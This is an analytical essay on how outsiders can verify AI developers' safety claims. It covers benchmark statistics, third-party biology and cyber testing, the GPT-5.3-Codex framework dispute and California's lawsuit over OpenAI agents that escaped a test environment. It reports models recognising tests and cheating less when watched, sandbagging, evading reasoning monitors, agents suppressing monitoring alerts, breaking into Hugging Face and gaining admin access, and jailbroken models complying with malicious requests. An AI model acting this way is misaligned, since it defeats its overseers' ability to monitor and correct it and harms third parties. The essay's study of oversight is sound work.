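Rerunning a public benchmark can cost little relative to a state budget. OpenAI charges $8 for a million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 for a million output tokens. If a benchmark had 1,000 tasks, each using 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, the run would cost $6,000, or $6 per task.

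Deciding whether a rerun contradicts the developer's result is harder, because scores vary by chance. If two equally good models each solve about half the tasks on a benchmark, their scores will differ by an average of 5.6 points with 100 tasks and 1.8 points with 1,000. A 5.2-point gain could therefore easily be luck on the shorter test, but is much less likely to be luck on the longer one.

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests private. Published questions end up in training data, and some answers are dangerous. OpenAI built one test, Bio-Probe, from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. The academics could confirm that their results were unpublished, but they would need the model's predictions to check its score. The test is also small, so each result makes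 up nearly 5 percent of it.

The two pandemic scientists worked in a secure environment with a "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which lacked the biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" but withholds the findings because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a sound reason, but readers have little more than the verdict to go on. The verdict also covers only this style of prompting, and an expert who spent weeks working with the model might get more out of it.

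Outsiders can't test claims about process and internal use by buying access to the model, because those claims depend on what people inside the company did. When OpenAI names an outside firm such as Sequitur, it at least gives readers someone who could contradict it, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents that. Internal use is harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the previous model, reports that the company monitors all internal work in which Astra-based models use tools, and that it paused workloads that didn't comply with its safeguards until they did. A checker would need a list of those workloads and a way to find any that were missing from it. Someone with continuing access to the company's systems, like the access that staff of the evaluator METR now have at Anthropic, could do that.

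A lab can check a calorie count, but no measurement can settle whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each severe risk. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". American securities law offers a way to test such opinions. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a company's stated opinion can be false if the company doesn't hold it or if the statement contains an untrue fact. A regulator could apply the same tests to a system card by reading the memos that led to the release. Outsiders can also compare a release with the developer's own framework, as critics did with the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

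### What SecureBio found before the release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from AI, showed how much outside testing depends on access. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model. Some had full production safeguards. In others, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology, leaving only the model's training to refuse. The railfree version had neither protection.

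One test consisted of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on their orders. With classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received refused 2.1 percent of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied an updated version a week later, and it refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

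Customers could not have found this gap, because the classifiers in the versions with production safeguards blocked every request throughout. The gap would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. If the classifiers missed one dangerous request in 100, a model that refuses 2 percent of what reaches it would answer nearly all of the missed requests.

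The useful test needed a version of the model that OpenAI doesn't sell, so SecureBio could run it only with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI also set the dates and suggested ways to get the model's best performance, though SecureBio controlled its own methods. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

SecureBio's scores broadly agree with the card. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions, the first version scored about 61 percent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the human experts' score of 21.6 percent. It scored slightly higher on a second knowledge test and lower on two others. Mowshowitz reads the card's biology results as similarly mixed, with small declines on some tests and small gains on others.

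These percentages leave out questions that the model refused to answer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 49 right, it is correct on 61 percent of the questions it answered and 49 percent of all the questions. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. The first is a better guide to what the model knows, and the second to how often a customer would get a correct answer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models' hacking ability, also with safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in. This result supports OpenAI's statement that the models meet its Critical threshold for hacking, but it doesn't show what a customer could do with the safeguards on.

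The claim more worth checking is that GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of the High threshold for AI self-improvement, since falling short spares OpenAI work.

### Two scores for one name

Outsiders who retest a model have sometimes got very different results from the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got about 10 percent.

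OpenAI hadn't necessarily lied. Its December chart also gave a lower figure, close to Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and noted that its own run used 290 problems while OpenAI's may have used an earlier set of 180. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the released version was a different model tuned for use in products. So the name "o3" covered at least two models, and customers could buy only the weaker one.

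Epoch was only partly an outsider. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open about this. It still published a score that embarrassed its funder, which the auditors at Blakely never did. Those early scores are now out of date. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch.

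Meta's case looks worse. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta noted in small print that the entry was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. Anyone could download the released model, and users soon noticed that it wrote differently from the one on the leaderboard. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, tightened their rules, and added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

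Meta had in effect sent the judges a special batch. USP guards against this with supplements by buying certified products from shops.

Meta had also tested many versions privately before releasing Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 on LMArena. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but the statistical effect of picking the highest score isn't in dispute. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a typical error of 10 points in either direction, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, because the developer has picked the luckiest variant.

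Downloadable models are the closest thing in AI to packaged food. CAISI ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers and published the test results in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American leadership, which gave readers reason to question CAISI's neutrality. But anyone with enough hardware could download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, which is a better safeguard than trusting CAISI.

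A downloaded model also stays the same, while a developer can change one that it hosts. In its September card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch.

### How a score moves without a lie

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, varied widely with the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and its moves back. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the model scored 99.9 percent with a harness OpenAI had built, in a run that cost $19,000. With the benchmark's default harness, the model scored 62.7 percent and the run cost $26,000. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on its previous work.

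Both figures are true. The higher one is arguably better evidence of what the model can do, since customers can also write good harnesses. The lower one is fairer for comparing the model with others that used the default harness. For a dangerous ability the higher figure matters more, because a criminal would use whatever harness worked best. A developer that ran only the default harness could honestly report a score below its own danger threshold.

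Allowing repeated attempts also raises a model's score, just as more random checks make an inspector likelier to find a false label. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of the problems on a test of analysing compiled software within four attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 70 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt could match that, since 1 − 0.3⁴ is 99.2 percent. A tester who allowed one attempt and got 70 percent would have a result consistent with OpenAI's figure, but might think the company had exaggerated.

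Developers also publish false figures by mistake. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September with incorrect scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. It corrected the scores on 22 September, and the error seems to have been unintentional. The same mistake on a food label would count as misbranding, but the state AI acts would probably not penalise it.

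Outsiders could still check a score if the developer published the exact model version, harness, number of attempts and spending limit beside it, much as the FDA specifies test conditions for nutrition figures. An outsider who used the same settings and got a much lower result would then have evidence of a false statement, or at least of an error. Without the settings, the developer can always blame the difference on the outsider's method.

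### When a benchmark stops measuring ability

A correct score can still mislead if the benchmark no longer measures ability well. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 problems are real ones from public software projects, and OpenAI had people screen them in 2024. For each problem, the model changes the project's code, and the benchmark runs tests to see whether the change works.

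In February 2026 OpenAI said that scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among frontier models. Its staff had reviewed 138 problems that o3 couldn't solve consistently and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests, many of which rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models could reproduce the original programmers' fixes, or details of the problems, from memory. The models had seen some of the problems in training, and researchers call this contamination.

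Together, these two faults make high scores suspicious. About 82 of the 138 problems were faulty, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 without memorization, the highest score without it would be about 84 percent. A model that had memorized the original fix could still pass, because it would write the code that the faulty test expects. The best models were scoring around 81 percent. Any gain above that might come from better memorization of the answers, and nobody could tell from the score.

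Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions similar to the old ones. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 percent on a hacking benchmark to 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical software flaws. Those flaws are publicly documented, so the model may have learned many of them in training. But the new version may also be harder, so the drop alone doesn't establish contamination.

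Benchmarks also become less useful when models pass nearly every question, which is why OpenAI dropped two of its tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. For general safety, it built harder tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. This is sensible engineering, but it favours newer models. If an old and a new model each mishandle one request in ten, but never the same ones, a test made only of the old model's failures gives the old model 0 percent and the new one 100 percent, though neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its September card, noting that it designed its jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models.

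The company also warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with those in its newest cards, because its tests and grading change. Illinois will collect risk summaries in a form that computers can compare from year to year. Some differences between years will reflect a new test rather than a false statement.

Outsiders can check a public benchmark, but its questions leak into training data. A developer can delay this by keeping its test private, but then outsiders can't check it. SecureBio and AISI avoid much of this problem by holding tests of their own, and a state could pay such an organisation to write new questions for each release.

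### Models that recognise the test

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model is evaluation-aware when it detects that it is being tested, for example because the scenario is too tidy or the task resembles a known benchmark. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it ordinarily behaves.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a yogurt contains as much sugar in the laboratory as in the customer's kitchen. Food tests have failed because people interfered, as when milk suppliers added melamine to fool the nitrogen test for protein. The closest parallel is the plant at Blakely, where workers cleaned thoroughly before the auditor came and let the mess return afterwards. An inspector can catch this by arriving without warning. The equivalent for a model is a test it can't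 distinguish from ordinary work, and such tests get harder to write as models get better at spotting them.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gives an idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of the model on a "honeypot", a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when told in one added sentence that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and covered one unusual task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

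Suppose a model cheats 34 percent of the time in ordinary use and 7 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the developer will measure:

7r + 34(1 − r) percent

At r = 0.5 the result is 20.5 percent. At r = 0.9 it is 9.7 percent, less than a third of the true rate. To work back to the true rate, a reader needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

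cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic's latest system card is unclear about how often this happens and offers little on how much it matters. The card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable's sister model. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity go through transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge model score each one from 1 to 10. In 43 percent of them the score was 6 or higher, which meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For earlier Claude models the share was between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring this and for acknowledging that it lowers its confidence. But a choice can change for better or worse, and a bare 43 percent doesn't show by how much the safety results are too optimistic.

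Evaluation awareness also weakens outside checks. A model that recognises a test when its developer runs it will probably also recognise it when an independent laboratory does, and the second result will seem to confirm the first. Mowshowitz worries about OpenAI's biology scores for the same reason. A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio's results don't rule this out, since the model might have sandbagged those tests too. OpenAI also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

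More realistic tests would help, because a model should find real work harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given the company's coding agent. In it, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't repeat the simulation, because the tasks are internal to OpenAI. OpenAI later added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

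### What developers leave out

The easiest check is to look for what a company has not disclosed, which takes a checklist and no access to the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the effects of their models after release.

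The researchers had also changed their questions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. The index gives points for disclosing information whether or not it is accurate, so IBM's score of 95 shows that it answered nearly every question but not whether its answers were true.

Some gaps in the GPT-6.2 card are easy to defend, such as the withheld findings of the two pandemic scientists, but others leave claims that no test result could contradict. Sequitur's new test asked GPT-6.2 Astra to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result, so no result can count as crossing it. A regulator could ask the company to set a numerical threshold before it tests the next model.

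A checklist can't reveal a test that a developer ran and didn't mention. If OpenAI had given the same task to three firms and published only the most reassuring result, every sentence about that result could be true, and readers would have no reason to ask about the other two results. The other two firms and the staff who hired them would know that results had been left out.

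## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When the evidence is inside a company, outsiders can compare its promises with what it later admits, or try to force it to release its records. OpenAI's critics did both in 2026. In February a watchdog group used only documents OpenAI had published to accuse it of releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents, after demanding unpublished records from the company. No court has ruled on either accusation.

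### What the framework promised

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI wasn't sure that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

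A table in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the safeguards required for each rating. A High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. These safeguards include monitoring that catches and stops harmful actions, and limits on what the model can access.

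Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. If so, the company may have breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

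The dispute turned on a few words:

| Where | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | High cybersecurity capability requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's safeguards could undermine its control of all other risks |
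| System card, February 2026 | The framework's wording is "ambiguous", and OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

OpenAI said the safeguards weren't necessary because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

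OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework pairs safeguards with risks, and the only risk in the cybersecurity row that involves a misbehaving model is the one that mentions autonomy. A second table also ties a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy. At least one reader was unsure about the wording long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating but added "probably".

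The Midas Project's reading still fits the text better. The safeguards column makes large-scale internal deployment a condition for the misalignment safeguards, and autonomy isn't part of that condition. The framework also lists claims OpenAI could make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it is odd to treat it as a reason the requirement doesn't apply. The difference matters because, under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have to support that claim in a Safeguards Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews.

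Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release, not on the same day.

### Two standards of proof in one system card

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

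The system card has evidence for both sides. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the federal testing centre, saw it keep making progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But the model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, a security company. The 12 successes are also less impressive than they look, because OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance per attempt would pass 81 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is 0.81.

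The evidence was therefore inconclusive. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust way to measure it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for about five months, and it thought the results pointed to a low risk of misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

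### Why a breach was hard to prove

The Midas Project couldn't sue because only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. A representative of Bonta's office told Nolan the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

Suppose Bonta had sued. SB 53's good-faith exception covers a developer's statements, so it wouldn't directly excuse a failure to follow a framework. But the state would still have needed to win at least four arguments:

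| What the state would have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The framework called for the safeguards without long-range autonomy | The published text, which OpenAI reads differently |
| OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally | OpenAI's usage records |
| Its safeguards fell short of the High standard | The system card's concession about monitoring, and OpenAI's internal reports |
| SB 53 made this particular framework binding | OpenAI's own choice of which document to designate |

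If the state had a 70 percent chance of winning each point, and the points were independent, it would have had a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of winning all four. With a maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation, its expected return would have been at most $240,000. Based on the department's estimates for its gambling cases, the suit would have cost at least $1.65 million.

The last point in the table matters because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under SB 53. The document is undated, so it doesn't settle which framework was binding in February. If the governance framework already was, OpenAI could argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework didn't violate the act. The state could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as working together, and that the ban on misleading statements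 about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them.

A breach of OpenAI's governance framework would be much harder to prove. The framework has three tiers of cybersecurity risk, and the middle one closely matches the High rating. It lists no safeguards for that tier and promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" for all of OpenAI's models. It covers models released to the public and, "in some cases", models in internal use. An official would have to show that OpenAI's choice of safeguards was inappropriate, and the main witnesses on that question would be OpenAI's own experts.

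Other developers have divided their promises in a similar way. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of these disputes, Gallagher writes that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework just before SB 53 took effect, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher also notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

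A more precise promise is easier to test. Gallagher's example is xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and anyone could compare the two numbers. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models, but it had to defend that exception in public, whereas OpenAI could argue that it had never made the promise.

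Some people think loose frameworks are right for now, and according to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball shares the California policy report's doubt that lawmakers could currently write good technical standards. That is a reasonable argument against a legislature setting the numbers, but a developer could still set its own. For example, OpenAI could have promised not to let more than 100 employees use a High-rated model until a monitor was checking each of the model's actions and could block them. An investigator could then use a list of users and the monitor's logs to check whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

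### The break-in and the lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state of California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

The safeguards at issue in February came up again after the break-in, when some experts asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Those protections might not have stopped the agents, which ran on later models than GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI had warned in the February card that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could plausibly succeed if it tried to sabotage the company's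 research or escape.

On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). This is a milder accusation than lying, because a company can sincerely describe an environment as isolated without having tested it enough to know.

Bonta went further when he sued in San Francisco on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made assurances about its testing that misled its customers and the public. The first two columns below give the state's version of events, which OpenAI has not had to answer in court:

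| What OpenAI told the public | What the state alleges | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It ran its experimental tests under strict control, with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources | Monitoring alerts, and who read them |
| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from breaking out and doing damage | OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" environment and pressed on despite evidence that it couldn't contain the models | Security reviews from before July |
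| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments | Settings for each test run |

The last allegation is weaker evidence of deception than the others. Testers often need a model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. OpenAI also disclosed in its 2025 framework that it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. But isolating the test environment matters more when the safeguards are removed, which makes the second allegation more important.

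The second is also the one for which the break-in is the best evidence. One escape shows that the environment wasn't isolated, just as one wheat-contaminated capsule shows that a supplement isn't wheat-free. But it doesn't show that OpenAI knew this when it described the environment as secure. To prove that, the state would need the security reviews or employee testimony.

### Two older laws

The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, under which the state can sue to stop conduct that endangers the public. That page doesn't cite SB 53, and neither the complaint's opening paragraphs nor the Associated Press report on the suit, Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), mentions it. New York's Attorney General made a similar choice of laws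 in his 2015 action over herbal supplements. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a breach of it might count as unfair competition. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups used the Unfair Competition Law against five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a judge who counted more than 400 violations could impose more than SB 53's $1 million maximum. OpenAI has far more than 400 customers in California, though it isn't clear how a judge would count violations here.

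The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement by OpenAI. California Attorney General Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. If Bonta wins on that claim alone, the court might never decide whether OpenAI's assurances were false. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which may matter more to him than a finding about what the company wrote.

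Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He said the company had also engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

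The complaint about being singled out has some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. But other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI accurately described its own test environments.

OpenAI can also fairly point out that its own publications supplied some of the state's evidence. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure, in early October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites a research report that OpenAI published a month later, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither, so other developers' lawyers may advise their clients to publish less.

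### More than 80 incidents

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that did not come from a system card. He also alleges that agents attacked a foreign government's database of health information, and that others gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Pusateri did not address the figure in the statement that the Associated Press quoted.

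It is hard to know how alarming the number is without more detail. 80 incidents would be one in every 125 tests if OpenAI ran 10,000 comparable tests, but one in 12,500 if it ran a million. The state's summary also doesn't define "lost control", which might cover anything from an agent that opened a web page it shouldn't have to one that broke into another company. The count can include only incidents that OpenAI noticed, which is a serious limitation because, by the state's account, the company missed the signs of the Hugging Face attack for weeks.

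Investigators usually settle such questions with documents, but Bonta says he didn't get them. He alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has been sharing information with his office. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the responses.

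Bonta's trouble with the subpoenas suggests that a state might struggle to get the test logs behind a capability claim. A subpoena legally requires a company to answer, but a company that gives an inadequate answer loses little until the state persuades a judge to intervene. The FDA often had a milder form of this problem, since it could see a food company's evidence for some claims only if the company agreed. A lawsuit puts the state in a stronger position, because a judge supervises discovery and can punish a party that withholds documents, but it takes more staff. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as the governor proposed for enforcing all of SB 53.

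### Why the break-in fell outside SB 53

Before Bonta sued, Politico had reported that the Hugging Face attack triggered none of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web. OpenAI announced the incident voluntarily on 21 July. The duty to report critical safety incidents mostly depends on the harm that follows. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that a company generally has 15 days to report a loss of control that leads to injuries or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company apparently doesn't have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers and reads files but hurts nobody.

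PCA's managers in Blakely had several positive salmonella tests on file before anyone fell ill. An AI developer can similarly build up a record of near misses that the state never sees. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of internal-use risks, but nobody has to check whether they mention every escape.

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by extending SB 53 to models during training and evaluation, and by requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

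That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the alleged attack on OpenAI's own systems, which involved no third party, or an agent that switched off its monitoring and then did nothing else, so it's unclear how many of the 80 incidents it would cover. Neither news report of the proposal mentions an outside check on whether a developer's monitoring works. Without one, the state would rely on the developer to notice its own failures.

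Reactions were mixed, partly because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could be needed but also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford them. OpenAI had made the same point about smaller companies in a 2025 letter that argued for fewer state requirements. Calvin, who had criticised the company in February, welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

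OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. The company did not say whether it would monitor models in training if they didn't act.

### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Other officials have challenged OpenAI's assurances about its consumer products. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The main allegation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI CEO*, is that the company ignored experts' warnings and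 falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The company says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission can investigate a system card under its existing powers over deceptive claims, without a federal AI disclosure law. It has not announced any findings.

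### What the public learned from each route

The complaints and investigations differed mostly in whether anyone could compel OpenAI to answer:

| Route | Power to demand evidence | What it added to OpenAI's published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project complaint | None | OpenAI's statement that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the lack of long-range autonomy |
| California's subpoenas and lawsuit | Subpoenas, then court-supervised discovery | The alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control, and the state's account of how little OpenAI handed over |
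| Florida's lawsuit | Discovery | Allegations about ChatGPT, not about test environments |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas | Nothing public so far |

The Midas Project's complaint got little new information out of OpenAI, but it cost almost nothing and came within days. By comparing the system card with the framework, the group drew attention to a concession that OpenAI had placed deep in a long technical document, under a heading about internal deployment. A state lawyer could make the same comparison for every release. This could reveal contradictions between the two documents, but not which safeguards were running at the time.

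California used its powers to obtain a number that outsiders couldn't have worked out from anything OpenAI had published. The public knows it only because Bonta chose to include it in a complaint. If his office had settled quietly, or kept the investigation confidential as it did in February, the admission might have stayed in a government file.

Hugging Face, not a regulator or watchdog, discovered the July break-in and told OpenAI, much as melamine in Chinese milk came to light because infants fell sick. This kind of detection depends on a victim outside the company who is alert enough to notice. The state alleges that agents also took over some of OpenAI's own systems, where only OpenAI's staff were in a position to notice.

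## METR inside Anthropic, and the new audit laws

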